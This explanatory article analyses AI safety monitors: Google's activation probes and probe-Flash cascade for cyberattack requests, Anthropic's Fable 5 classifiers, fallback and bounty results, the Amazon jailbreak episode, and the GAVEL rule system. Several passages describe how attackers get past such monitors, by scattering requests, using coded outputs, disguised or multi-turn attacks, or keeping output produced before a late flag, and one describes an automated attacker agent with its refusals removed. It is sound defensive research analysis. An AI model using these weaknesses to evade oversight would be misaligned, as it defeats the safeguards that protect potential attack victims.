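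One remedy is to train the probe on long prompts. A probe trained this way missed 1.34% of long attacks and had a weighted error of 2.38%, lower than any probe trained without them. But long prompts produce a lot of data. In a model that represents each token as 4,096 numbers, a million-token prompt produces about 4 billion numbers per layer. Google could not fit all the activations into the memory of its AI chips and had to keep moving data in and out during training, which raised the training cost 22-fold. The team therefore looked for a probe that could learn from short prompts and still work on long ones.

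### Attention, maxima and moving windows

All the new probes first pass each token's activations through a neural network with two layers of width 100, which gives a result $y_j$ for token $j$. The designs differ in how they combine these results into one score for the prompt.

An *attention probe* learns which tokens to count most. It has several *heads*, each with two learned lists of weights. The list $v$ gives the token's score, $v \cdot y_j$, as in a linear probe. The list $q$ gives a second number, $q \cdot y_j$, that determines how much the token counts in the average. With $H$ heads, the output before the constant and the sigmoid is

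$$f_{\text{attention}} = \sum_{h=1}^{H} \frac{\sum_{j} e^{\,q_h \cdot y_j}\,(v_h \cdot y_j)}{\sum_{j} e^{\,q_h \cdot y_j}}$$

Suppose a probe with one head gives the suspicious token in the example an attention value of 5 and every other token 0. The suspicious token has a weight of $e^5 \approx 148$, and the other tokens have a combined weight of 99, so the suspicious token has 60% of the total weight. The weighted average score is 1.92 and the output is 0.71, which is high enough for a flag.

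At 900,000 tokens, the same attention value gives the suspicious token less than 0.02% of the total weight, and the output falls back to 0.27. To keep half of the weight, the token would need an attention value of about 4.6 in the short prompt and 13.7 in the long one. Training only on short prompts does not push a probe to learn values that large. Google's attention probe missed 9.98% of short attacks and 87.88% of long ones. It flagged none of the long harmless prompts, which contradicts a passage where Kramár and colleagues describe its weakness on long prompts as overtriggering.

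Attention probes are cheap to run even on long prompts, because the weighted average can be updated one token at a time. If $A_n$ is a head's average after $n$ tokens and $\beta_{n+1}$ is the new token's share of the total weight so far, then

$$A_{n+1} = A_n + \beta_{n+1}\,(v \cdot y_{n+1} - A_n)$$

The probe needs to store only two numbers per head, the average and the total weight, and can discard each token's activations after using them.

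The *MultiMax* probe replaces the weighted average with a maximum for each head:

$$f_{\text{MultiMax}} = \sum_{h=1}^{H} \max_{j}\,(v_h \cdot y_j)$$

Different heads can respond to different tokens, so several parts of an attack request can raise the total. Extra text can't dilute the score, but harmless text can still produce a high maximum by chance. The standard version, trained and tested with this formula, missed 0.4% of long attacks and flagged 7.76% of long harmless prompts. An attention probe that switched to maxima only after training flagged 43.97% of the long harmless prompts.

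The design that the team selected for further experiments combines attention with a moving window of ten tokens. It computes an attention-weighted average inside each window and then takes the highest window average. For one head,

$$\bar v_t = \frac{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t} \alpha_j\,(v \cdot y_j)}{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t} \alpha_j}, \qquad f_{\text{rolling}} = \max_t \bar v_t$$

where $\alpha_j$ is proportional to $e^{\,q \cdot y_j}$. In the example, the suspicious token now competes with nine neighbours instead of 99 or 899,999. With an attention value of 5, it receives 94% of the weight in its window, and the output is 0.88 whatever the length of the prompt. If the probe weighted all ten tokens equally, the output would be only 0.34. So the learned attention weights determine whether one striking token is enough or whether its neighbours must also look suspicious.

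This probe has ten heads and was trained without any long prompts. It missed 3.03% of long attacks and flagged 1.23% of long harmless prompts, largely solving the problem that caused the linear probe to fail.

The team also ran an automated search with AlphaEvolve, a Google system that has a language model repeatedly rewrite a program and keeps the versions that score best. Starting from an attention probe, the search tried about 2,500 designs. The team kept two, both of which use maxima as MultiMax does, and the final one reached a weighted error of 2.53%. The search used some long prompts to score candidates, so long-context data influenced this design even though the team later retrained the probe without those prompts.

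The difference between the selected probe and the AlphaEvolve design is too small to matter. The team trained every design 100 times from different random starting points, kept the run that did best on validation data, and used resampling to estimate how often one design would beat another. By this estimate, the selected probe beat the AlphaEvolve design 51% of the time and the plain attention probe more than 99% of the time. The choice of design mattered far more than the random starting point. A typical run of the averaging linear probe had an error of 6.4%, compared with less than 3% for the best designs. Choosing the best of 100 runs usually lowered the error by about 0.3 percentage points.

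The more complex probe designs may be unnecessary for tasks where the data doesn't change in this way between training and use. The team tested the designs on public classification tasks with an open Gemma model, using training and test data of the same kind, and the plain attention probe did as well as any other.

### The selected probe against Flash

The table compares three probes with Flash and the more capable Gemini 2.5 Pro as text classifiers. Lower figures are better throughout.

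| Test data | Averaging linear probe | Attention probe | Selected probe | Flash | Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary short prompts flagged | 1.05% | 0.3% | 0.7% | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| Ordinary long prompts flagged | 0.5% | 0.0% | 1.23% | 0.7% | 0.2% |
| Short hard negatives flagged | 11.41% | 10.07% | 6.71% | 14.09% | 6.71% |
| Multi-turn hard negatives flagged | 8.20% | 3.28% | 11.48% | 19.67% | 13.11% |
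| Short attacks missed | 13.69% | 9.98% | 8.58% | 8.58% | 16.01% |
| Long attacks missed | 99.13% | 87.88% | 3.03% | 6.06% | 13.42% |
| Multi-turn attacks missed | 63.32% | 35.91% | 26.25% | 13.51% | 20.85% |
| Known jailbreaks missed | 70.48% | 2.40% | 2.41% | 8.74% | 10.64% |
| Adaptive red teaming missed | 47.56% | 43.39% | 42.46% | 20.65% | 33.87% |
| Weighted error | 6.18% | 3.53% | 2.64% | 2.04% | 2.21% |

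The selected probe and Flash can be compared most directly on the short security requests, because they missed exactly the same share of attacks there. The probe flagged 6.71% of hard negatives, and Flash flagged 14.09%. A probe that detected only the topic of hacking would have flagged nearly all of them, as one of Schwarz's probes did. Google's result supports the view that a probe can learn more than the topic if its training data contain good lookalikes.

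But the probe's advantage over Flash was measured on few prompts. The percentages are consistent with a test set of 149 hard negatives, of which the probe flagged 10 and Flash 21. At that sample size, the true rates could plausibly be about 4 to 12% for the probe and 9 to 21% for Flash.

The probe also had the advantage of training on prompts that experts had labelled, while Flash had only a written instruction. The experts had to decide where explaining an attack becomes enabling one, and a classifier trained on their decisions can learn to apply the same threshold. The probe's better score may therefore come more from learning the experts' conventions than from additional information in the activations. The team tried eight other instructions for the language models, and none reduced both kinds of error. They did not report fine-tuning Flash on the labelled examples, which would have been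 a fairer test.

Flash did much better than the probe on attacks unlike those in the probe's training data. It missed 20.65% of the adaptive red-teaming prompts, while the probe missed 42.46%. Flash also missed about half as many multi-turn attacks as the probe, which had been trained on only 41 examples of them. The probe's weaknesses are serious in a system meant to stop determined attackers, and Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks. The probe caught more of the known jailbreaks than Flash, which is consistent with Fomin's comparison of a probe with Llama Guard.

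Overall, Flash had the lower weighted error, 2.04% against the probe's 2.64%, but this gap is also less reliable because it depends partly on very few prompts. The 812 long ordinary prompts make up half of the most heavily weighted part of the error. The probe flagged ten of them and Flash flagged six, and that difference of four prompts accounts for about 0.2 of the 0.6 percentage points between the two scores.

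The ranking also depends on the weights. In an earlier version of the analysis, the team gave missed attacks a weight of 1 instead of 5. With its threshold reset for those weights, the selected probe had an error of 0.88%, compared with 0.94% for Pro and 1.32% for Flash. It flagged only 2.01% of short hard negatives, but missed 16.71% of short attacks and 69.61% of the red-teaming prompts. The team raised the weight to 5 because these miss rates were so high. Flash returns a verdict instead of a score, so it has no threshold to adjust when the weights change. This puts it at a disadvantage under any weighting it wasn't instructed to follow.

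The paper's main results contradict its statement that the moving-window probe, when scored with the MultiMax formula, "outperforms all LLMs". The probe's weighted error in the main table is 2.50%, which is lower than the 3.71% for Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, the smallest language model tested, but higher than the errors for Flash and Pro. Even under the earlier weights, its error is slightly higher than Pro's, at 0.95% versus 0.94%. The table does support the introduction's more modest claim that the best probes are comparable to Flash and Pro at a fraction of the cost. The team estimates that the probes cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run.

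### What a flag is worth when attacks are rare

The earlier example of a million requests can now be repeated with Google's error rates. Let $\pi$ be the share of requests that are attacks, $m$ the miss rate and $f$ the false positive rate. The probability that a flagged request is an attack is

$$P(\text{attack} \mid \text{flag}) = \frac{\pi\,(1-m)}{\pi\,(1-m) + (1-\pi)\,f}$$

We again assume that 100 of a million requests are attacks, and use the selected probe's rates for short prompts, $m = 8.58\%$ and $f = 0.7\%$.

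- The probe catches about 91 of the 100 attacks.
- It also flags about 7,000 of the 999,900 harmless requests.
- About one flag in 78 is therefore correct, or 1.3%.

Flash catches the same number of attacks and flags about 3,000 harmless requests, so one in 34 of its flags is correct. For half of the flags to be correct, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.009%, or roughly one in 11,000 harmless requests. At that rate, even Google's large set of ordinary prompts would produce only three false alarms.

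The example favors the probe by assuming that attackers write like the experts who supplied the short test prompts. If every attack were as well disguised as the red-teaming prompts, the probe would catch about 58 of the 100 and still flag the same 7,000 harmless requests. The example also doesn't account for the kinds of harmless requests a service receives. One for security teams would get many more requests like the hard negatives, which the probe flags about ten times as often as ordinary prompts.

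As a filter for closer examination, however, the probe reduces a million requests to about 7,100, which contain nine-tenths of the undisguised attacks.

### A cascade with two thresholds

Google's cascade uses Flash for the closer examination, but only where the probe is unsure. It has two thresholds, $\tau_1$ and $\tau_2$, and treats a request with probe score $s$ as follows:

$$\text{verdict} = \begin{cases} \text{harmless} & \text{if } s \le \tau_1 \\ \text{Flash decides} & \text{if } \tau_1 < s < \tau_2 \\ \text{attack} & \text{if } s \ge \tau_2 \end{cases}$$

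This can be more accurate than either classifier alone. Suppose, for example, that there are six requests, ordered from lowest to highest probe score.

| | A | B | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | harmless | harmless | attack | harmless | attack | attack |
| Flash's verdict | harmless | harmless | attack | harmless | attack | harmless |

Used alone, Flash misclassifies only F but needs six calls. The probe with a single threshold also makes at least one mistake, because the attack C scores lower than the harmless request D. With two thresholds, $\tau_1$ between B and C and $\tau_2$ between D and E, the probe clears A and B and flags E and F, and Flash classifies C and D. This classifies all six requests correctly with two Flash calls.

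To find the best thresholds for real data, the team starts with a policy that sends every request to Flash and calculates what changes as the probe takes over from both ends. For each request $i$, let $\ell_-^{(i)}$ be the weighted loss if the probe calls it harmless, $\ell_+^{(i)}$ the loss if the probe calls it an attack, and $\ell_{\text{Flash}}^{(i)}$ the loss from Flash's verdict. If the probe clears the $k$ lowest-scoring of $N$ requests, the loss changes by

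$$L(k) = \sum_{i=0}^{k-1}\left(\ell_-^{(i)} - \ell_{\text{Flash}}^{(i)}\right)$$

and if it flags the $k$ highest-scoring requests, the loss changes by

$$R(k) = \sum_{i=N-k}^{N-1}\left(\ell_+^{(i)} - \ell_{\text{Flash}}^{(i)}\right)$$

Each mistake in the example adds 1 to the loss, so $L(2) = 0$, and $R(2) = -1$ because the probe corrects Flash's mistake on F. Using the probe's answer for one more request at either end adds a mistake, so $L(3) = 1$ and $R(3) = 0$.

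The two ends don't affect each other as long as they don't overlap, so the total change in loss is $L(k_L) + R(k_R)$ and the number of calls saved is $k_L + k_R$. A program can therefore search quickly by computing the two curves separately, smoothing each into a convex shape, and repeatedly extending whichever end adds less loss per call saved. This gives the lowest achievable error for every budget. If a budget falls between two pairs of thresholds, the operator can meet it by using one pair for part of the traffic and the other for the rest. The policy with the lowest error overall needs only one fixed pair.

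According to Kramár and colleagues, a cascade of the selected probe and Flash had a lower weighted error than Flash alone at roughly one-fiftieth of the inference cost. The paper gives the share of requests sent to Flash as 8% in one place and about 3% in another. If every request cost the same to run on Flash, these shares would mean about one-twelfth and one-thirty-third of the full cost. One-fiftieth is possible if the requests sent to Flash are shorter than average. By any of these figures, the cascade is much cheaper than running Flash on every request.

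Its gain in accuracy depends on which requests go to Flash. If the cascade sent it a random 8%, the expected error would be

$$0.92 \times 2.64\% + 0.08 \times 2.04\% \approx 2.59\%$$

which is hardly better than the probe and worse than Flash. To beat both, the cascade must send Flash the requests on which the probe is likely to be wrong, and keep those on which the probe is more reliable than Flash. The middle of the probe's score range is a sensible place to look for the first kind. A disguised attack that the probe confidently scores as harmless never reaches Flash, however, so the cascade can't repair the probe's worst misses on the red-teaming prompts.

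The evidence that the cascade is more accurate than Flash is weak. The team warns that most of the confidence intervals overlap and advises caution about the apparent ranking of the methods. The intervals for the probes also include only the variation between training runs, while those for Flash include only the uncertainty from small test sets. The team also used the test data to pick the best points on the cost curves. They argue that this is harmless because they varied only one parameter, but it probably makes the cascade look slightly better than it would on new data.

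Flash gave better results as the second judge than the more capable Pro at every cost, even though the cost estimate left out the extra text that Pro generates while reasoning. Pro missed more attacks than Flash in all five attack datasets, so in that role it would let more of the uncertain attacks through.

On live traffic, the number of calls to Flash would depend on how many harmless requests score between the two thresholds. The test data can't provide a good estimate of this because they contain a large share of attacks. For a million requests, sending 3% to Flash means 30,000 calls and sending 8% means 80,000, both several times the 7,100 requests that the probe alone would flag. The number of calls depends mostly on the lower threshold. Raising it reduces calls but clears more requests without a second check by Flash, including some attacks that Flash would have caught.

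## Anthropic's probes, from Claude Opus 4.6 to Claude Fable 5

Anthropic has published less about the accuracy of its cyber probes than Google has, but more about what happens to a user after a flag. Between February and June 2026, the company moved from probes that only informed its staff to a system that stops the model partway through a task.

### Opus 4.6: monitoring without blocking

Claude Opus 4.6 came out on February 5, 2026. In Anthropic's post on the model's security skills, Carlini, Lucas and colleagues reported that they had used it to find more than 500 high-severity vulnerabilities in open-source software. They also introduced cyber-specific probes that read the model's activations while it writes an answer. Carlini and colleagues didn't give the probes' error rates or say how many there were, but Cyber Security News reported six.

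The probes supported Anthropic's Safeguards team, which identifies and responds to misuse. Carlini and colleagues wrote that the company "may institute real-time intervention", including blocking, and expected this to hinder legitimate research and some defensive work. Axios' *Anthropic's new model is a pro at finding security flaws* (2026) also described blocking as possible, while Fortune (2026) listed it among the enforcement powers the company was already expanding. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 lists Opus 4.6 as a model without cyber safeguards that include blocking, which supports the reading that blocking was only a possibility.

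A probe used only to inform staff doesn't need to be as accurate as one used for blocking. A false alarm takes some of an analyst's time, but the user never notices. Investigators can also look for accounts with many flags, so even an inaccurate probe is useful to them.

Anthropic introduced blocking in stages. It released Claude Mythos Preview, a stronger model from April, only to vetted partners. Probes monitored three categories of use, according to *Section 3*, a summary of the cyber chapter in that model's system card. The publicly available Opus 4.7 had safeguards that could block high-risk cyber requests, and Anthropic made the blocking much stricter in Fable 5.

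### The design behind Fable 5

Fable 5's cyber safeguards follow Constitutional Classifiers++, which Cunningham and colleagues published in January 2026 for requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic's previous system used one classifier for the prompt and another for the answer. Attackers got past it by scattering a request across a longer text, or by having the model answer in coded language that looked harmless without the prompt. An exchange classifier makes both harder because it judges the answer in light of the prompt.

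It also used a lot of compute, so the team had a smaller language model screen all traffic and pass only about 10% on to the larger one. The smaller model accounted for about 77% of the remaining compute. A probe can do the same screening with almost no extra compute.

Labels that cover whole exchanges make it hard to train a probe that scores an answer in progress. Suppose a conversation begins with ordinary chemistry and ends with weapon instructions. Ordinary training would push the probe to score the chemistry as harmful too. Cunningham and colleagues therefore weight each position by the probe's own score there. If $\bar z_t$ is the score averaged over the 16 tokens up to position $t$, and $y$ is the label, the loss is

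$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_t w_t\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{CE}}\big(y, \sigma(\bar z_t)\big), \qquad w_t = \frac{e^{\bar z_t/\tau}}{\sum_{t'} e^{\bar z_{t'}/\tau}}$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{CE}}$ is the cross-entropy loss described earlier and $\tau$ controls how strongly the high scores dominate. The team set $\tau = 1$.

Take an exchange with three scores, −4, −4 and 3. The third position gets 99.8% of the weight.

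- If the exchange is harmful, the loss is about 0.06. With equal weights it would be 2.7, and training would push up the two low scores even though nothing harmful had happened yet.
- If the exchange is harmless, the loss is about 3.0. With equal weights it would be 1.0. The probe pays more for the single false alarm, which in live use would have cut off the answer.

The team tested the probe on about 7,000 exchanges from *red-teamers*, people who attack a system to find its weaknesses. They set the threshold so that the probe refused 0.1% of conversations in WildChat, a public collection. A probe that read every layer of the model missed about 1.4% of the attacks, and probes that read fewer layers did worse. The full probe beat the smaller language-model classifier and almost matched the larger one, but it flagged harmless scientific requests more often. A cyber version could likewise flag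 harmless requests from security professionals.

The probe and the classifier also tend to make different mistakes, so the final system combines their scores:

$$z_{\text{final}} = 0.55\,z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\,z_{\text{classifier}}$$

Suppose the system flags an exchange when $z_{\text{final}}$ is above 0. If the probe's score is 2 and the classifier's is −2, $z_{\text{final}}$ is 0.2 and the system flags the exchange, although the classifier alone would have cleared it. If the classifier's score is −3 instead, $z_{\text{final}}$ is −0.25 and the exchange passes. Anthropic's probe never blocks anything without the second classifier, whereas in Google's cascade a sufficiently high probe score is enough for a flag, and Flash alone decides the uncertain cases.

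### Cost, refusals and red-teaming

The table compares the four systems Cunningham and colleagues built. A serious jailbreak here means one that got answers to more than five of eight weapons-related questions, each with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

| System | Relative cost | Serious jailbreaks found | Attempts | Production requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for prompt and answer | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
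| One exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two language models | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and language model together | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The clearest result is that the last system uses about one-fortieth as much compute as the single exchange classifier and one-eighth as much as the cascade without a probe. In a month-long trial on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges to the second stage, and the system refused about 0.05%.

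The refusal rate is low, but the probe didn't lower it. The cascade without a probe had a refusal rate of only 0.036%. The paper's headline comparison is with an even older system, which had a rate of 0.38%.

The evidence for robustness is weaker than the hours of red-teaming suggest. Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system and found one serious jailbreak, but no universal jailbreak, defined in this test as one that worked on all eight questions. If the final system were no more robust than the first in the table, 198,000 attempts would produce about 3.7 serious jailbreaks on average, and there would be about a 12% chance of seeing one or none. The bounty rules, the questions and the protected models also changed between tests.

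A bounty can also miss jailbreaks that better-equipped attackers would find. Expert red-teamers working outside the program found universal jailbreaks for the cascade that had no probe, though they needed automated tools and a lot of effort. None of these tests involved cyberattacks, where harmless and harmful requests overlap much more than in weapons chemistry.

### Training data for long tasks

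Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on June 9, 2026, together with Mythos 5, the same model with some safeguards lifted for a small group of trusted partners. A probe screens all Fable 5 traffic and passes suspicious conversations to a trained language-model classifier. The probe and classifier together determine whether to block.

To build the training data, Anthropic collected cyber exchanges that broke its rules. It then altered them to resemble the kinds of jailbreaks that worried it most. Finally, it repeatedly added attacks that its automated red-teamers had generated. This last step addresses a weakness of Google's probe, which was trained without any rewritten attacks and missed 42% of them.

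Anthropic weighted the data toward long *agentic* tasks, in which the model takes many steps by itself, running commands and reading the results. It considers such tasks the source of widespread abuse. Someone who gets an agent to do the work, rather than asking how an exploit works and then building it themselves, can repeat the attack against many targets. Training a classifier mostly on short questions would also give it few examples of tasks where every step looks like ordinary programming.

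The emphasis likely makes the classifier more prone to miss short harmful requests. If most of the harmful examples build up over many steps, the classifier may learn to require more evidence than a short request contains.

### What Fable 5 blocks, and what users get instead

Anthropic designed Fable 5's safeguards to stop potentially harmful offensive uses, including dual-use work, rather than to isolate offensive intent. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic divides cyber requests into benign, ambiguous and harmful ones and says the classifiers block the last two. Looking for vulnerabilities counts as ambiguous, because a defender might be doing it. The classifiers also block some requests that are probably benign. Anthropic calls this buffer a "safety margin" and made it much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

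Anthropic lowered the probes' threshold until they caught nearly everything harmful, and accepted the false positives. This avoids the hardest problem for a probe, telling an attacker from a defender who writes the same thing, by treating both as suspect. Defenders who need the blocked help can apply for verified access to a model with fewer restrictions.

Falling back to another model makes this tolerable for everyone else. In Anthropic's own apps, Claude Opus 4.8 answers flagged requests in place of Fable, and the app notifies the user. Developers who use the API get a refusal with a stated category by default, but can choose automatic fallback.

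The fallback model is also good at security work, so how much a flagged user loses depends on the task. The table compares the two models on Anthropic's tests, using Mythos 5 to represent Fable 5 without its safeguards.

| Test | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| CyberGym: reproduce a known flaw from a description | 83.8% | 78.1% |
| OSS-Fuzz: find a flaw and gain at least some control over what the program writes to memory | 32.4% | 18.2% |
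| ExploitBench: share of the stages of an exploit completed | 78% | 40% |
| Firefox 147: build a working exploit from known crashes | 88.4% | 8.8% |

Falling back to Opus 4.8 removes most of the new model's help with building a working browser exploit, but little of its help with reproducing a known flaw. Fallback therefore mainly withholds what made the new model more dangerous than Opus 4.8, which is a sensible aim if one accepts the risk Opus 4.8 already posed.

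When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it announced that more than 95% of sessions had involved no fallback, so fewer than 5% had at least one request diverted. This figure isn't directly comparable with the weapons classifier's 0.05% refusal rate, because it counts sessions instead of requests and also covers the safeguards for biology, chemistry and attempts to copy the model's abilities. But if attackers are rare, nearly all of these fallbacks must affect harmless users.

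Ordinary refusal statistics can miss these false positives. Anthropic measured a refusal rate of 0.01% for Fable 5 on harmless but sensitive prompts sent without a system prompt. That test counts prompts the model declined to engage with, so it would presumably not count a harmless request that Opus 4.8 answered in full. Anthropic's chapter on cyber safeguards gives no false positive rate for security work, and the company acknowledges that it put coverage ahead of precision to launch sooner.

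### A flag after 27 turns

ExploitBench shows most clearly when the safeguards react. It contains 41 vulnerabilities in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. For each one, the model gets a vulnerable copy of the software and the patch that fixes it, and must build an exploit. Automatic checks record progress through 16 stages, from reaching the faulty code to running code of the attacker's choice.

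Anthropic ran Mythos 5 five times on each vulnerability in each of two setups, for a total of 410 episodes. In one setup the model made a single uninterrupted attempt, and in the other the software prompted it to continue if it stopped early. An episode could last up to 300 turns, where a turn is one step of the model's work. Fable 5's safeguards flagged 407 episodes (99.3%), after an average of 27 turns.

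This detection rate is excellent, although nobody in the test was trying to disguise the task. The delay is harder to interpret. A capable model can read a patch, work out the flaw and trigger a crash in far fewer than the maximum 300 turns, so a flag at turn 27 may come late even though it is only 9% of the way to the limit. Anthropic did not report how many of the 16 stages the model had completed when it was flagged. The average also hides the spread, since it would be 27 whether every episode was flagged at turn 27 or half were flagged at turn 1 and half at turn 53.

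The delay is surprising because the task's purpose is clear from the start, and a classifier that judged only the stated goal could have flagged it on the first turn. 10a Labs, a security company that tested the safeguards for Anthropic, found that the classifiers responded to risky keywords and also to a broader operational pattern once enough pieces had appeared together. This may explain the delay, since such a system could recognize an attack only after some of it had unfolded.

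At launch, Anthropic published results for Fable 5 in a mode that blocked flagged responses without falling back. The model made no progress on CyberGym, OSS-Fuzz, the Firefox test or a fourth benchmark of cyberattack scenarios, so the system evidently blocked its responses before they included anything that earned a score. The comparison did not include ExploitBench.

An attacker can still gain something useful from an attempt that scores zero. Notes on where a flaw lies and how to reach it earn no points in CyberGym, but the attacker can keep everything the model wrote before the flag and take it to another model. Detection from the first prompt could prevent this work from starting, while detection during an answer only limits how far it gets. The January paper's results have a similar limitation. Cunningham and colleagues counted an attack as stopped if the classifier flagged it at any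 point, even after harmful text had appeared, and they note that this may underestimate how often attacks succeed.

Anthropic concludes that Fable 5 gives no more help with cyber tasks than Opus 4.8, because the classifiers fire consistently and Opus 4.8 then takes over. This is plausible for a user who starts a task and lets it run. Testing it for a more careful user would require having Opus 4.8 continue from the work Fable 5 did before each flag, and comparing the result with Opus 4.8 working from the beginning.

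### How hard it is to break

Several groups tried to get past the safeguards before launch. Most of the results come from Anthropic's summaries, but the system card quotes the findings of the UK AI Security Institute, a government body.

The institute's results were the least favorable. Within a few hours, its red-teamers found a jailbreak that got the model to answer single questions about offensive cyber topics. After about two more days, they could sometimes get it to carry out several malicious steps in a row. They could not reliably get it to complete a long task, but testing was still under way when Fable 5 launched. The institute warned against using these times to judge the safeguards' relative strength, because it had to adapt its methods to a new setting.

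Another partner, which Anthropic doesn't name, found that Fable 5 complied with none of its harmful single-turn requests, with or without 30 publicly known jailbreaks. The two findings are compatible because, as with Google's probe, testing with only public jailbreaks can overstate how well a system resists a determined attacker.

A public bug bounty that paid for successful jailbreaks had drawn about 100,000 attempts by June 5. Anthropic estimates the effort at around 1,000 hours. Nobody found a universal jailbreak, defined here as one that unlocks most or all cyber tasks. Two attacks succeeded on individual tasks, both among the simpler and more dual-use ones.

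The bounty participants attacked Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards rather than Fable 5. The language-model classifier was the same, but a probe works only with the model whose activations it was trained on, so Anthropic had to train a separate probe on the same data. A private bounty on Fable 5 drew 2,000 submissions, none of which was a successful jailbreak. Participants also couldn't connect their own programs to the model or rewind a conversation after a block. Experts had needed automated tools to break the earlier weapons cascade, so the bounty left out an important type of attack.

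Anthropic's internal test included an automated attacker, an agent based on Opus 4.7 with its tendency to refuse removed, which tried to get each target model to complete short offensive tasks. It had up to 400 turns, could go back whenever the safeguards blocked it, and could divide the task into smaller pieces. It completed 73% of the tasks against Opus 4.7, 57% against Opus 4.8 and 5% against Fable 5. Since all three models faced the same attacker, this is the best evidence that the new safeguards are much harder to get around than the old ones. The tasks were mostly simple, so Anthropic argues that the remaining 5% is little evidence about serious attacks. But human testers at Trajectory Labs, an outside company, managed one serious task. They got Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards to exploit a vulnerability in Firefox, after spending five days adapting a method they had developed on an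 earlier version.

Anthropic expected the safeguards to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts, and planned to update them when someone found a way through. This is a modest standard, and it depends on Anthropic learning of a successful attack soon after it happens, which is far more likely when the attacker is a paid tester than a criminal.

### Why Fable 5 went offline

On June 12, three days after the launch, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The order gave no details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed to Bloomberg that the Commerce Department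 had sent it. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and users got Fable 5 back on July 1.

The government ordered the controls because of a report by researchers at Amazon. They had found a way around Fable 5's cyber safeguards and got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code that showed how to exploit the flaw.

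Anthropic complied but disputed that the bypass was dangerous. It reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* that Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tried, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. If so, the bypass gave attackers nothing they couldn't already get from other models. However, Anthropic made the comparison itself and had a stake in the result.

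The dispute follows partly from the design of the safeguards. Anthropic deliberately blocks a wide range of requests that are probably harmless, and says the Amazon bypass falls in that range. Blocking more of these requests makes it easier to find one that someone can coax the model into answering, and makes such a bypass less significant. An outside observer sees only that the model did something its developer meant to prevent. Anthropic and partners including Amazon, Microsoft and Google have since proposed rating jailbreaks on four criteria: how much they add to what other tools can do, how many kinds of attack they work for, how much skill they take to use, and how easily others could find them. On Anthropic's account, the Amazon bypass would score low on at least the first criterion.

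### A stricter classifier

Anthropic trained another classifier before bringing Fable 5 back. The company says it blocks the technique from the Amazon report in more than 99% of cases. That figure covers one known technique and doesn't predict how well the classifier will block others. Flagged requests still go to Opus 4.8. Anthropic also reported that the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had tested the old and new safeguards and considered both extraordinarily strong.

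It is unclear whether the new classifier reads activations. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 after US lifts export controls* (2026) describes it as detecting prompts linked to the jailbreak, and IBTimes UK's *'Do Not Small Talk Me, I'm Expensive, I'm Paranoid'* describes it as blocking requests before they reach Fable 5. If the second description is literally correct, the classifier screens prompts without reading Fable 5's activations, since the model computes none for a request it never receives.

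Anthropic acknowledged that the new classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. BridgeMind, which runs coding benchmarks, claimed that Fable 5's debugging score fell from 86.2 before the suspension to 25.9 after it, and blamed fallbacks to Opus 4.8. IBTimes UK notes that nobody has independently verified these results. Fallbacks alone would explain such a large drop only if Opus 4.8 did very badly on the same tasks, or if the benchmark counted blocked requests as failures.

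Anthropic therefore accepted more false alarms to stop behavior it considered routine defensive work. Google's error formula weights a missed attack by how much the developer wants to avoid it. After June 2026, that weight had to include the risk of losing the whole product for weeks over a single bypass. That risk gives a developer good reason to set a lower threshold than the danger of the requests alone would justify.

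## GAVEL: readable rules over a model's activations

Google's probes for cyberattack requests reduce a whole conversation to a single score. An analyst can see that the score crossed the threshold but not why. To change what a probe detects, the developer must label new examples and retrain it. GAVEL (Governance via Activation-based Verification and Extensible Logic) uses the activations to detect simpler behaviors, such as the model creating content or mentioning personal information. Written rules then combine these to define a misuse such as phishing, which means sending fake messages to trick people into giving up passwords or clicking malicious links.

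*GAVEL* (Rozenfeld, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2026), a paper by researchers at universities in Israel and India, introduced the method of the same name. In July 2026, SC Media's *New AI security approach analyzes model internals* reported that researchers were presenting GAVEL at Black Hat USA, a security conference, and said it was still a research project.

### From example sentences to a rule

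The building blocks are *cognitive elements*, which are recognizable things the model is doing or discussing. The paper defines 23. Seven are instructions to the user (such as to click a link or send money), three are tasks (creating content, building trust, and writing database queries), six are behaviors (such as making threats or posing as a human), and seven are topics (such as taxes or personal information).

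To train a detector for an element, the team had GPT-4.1 write about 300 short texts that express it, such as threatening sentences for "threaten". They then told the monitored model to think about the element while revising each text, and recorded its activations as it wrote. This gave more accurate detectors than simply running the texts through the model.

The activations come from the attention part of each layer. Detectors that used this part caught 95.5% of misuse on average, compared with 82.3% for detectors that used the MLP part. On Mistral 7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, the middle and later layers worked best.

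A small neural network reads the activations five tokens at a time and outputs a separate probability for each element. Each training example represented only one element, but the network often detected several at the same token.

An element counts as present if its probability has crossed a threshold anywhere in the conversation so far. The rule for phishing is then

$$\text{create content} \land (\text{click} \lor \text{provide} \lor \text{personal information})$$

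where $\land$ means "and" and $\lor$ means "or". "Click" and "provide" are instructions to click something or hand something over. When a rule fires, the software can stop the model, substitute a prepared answer or alter the activations to steer the model away from the misuse. Rozenfeld and colleagues tested only the detection.

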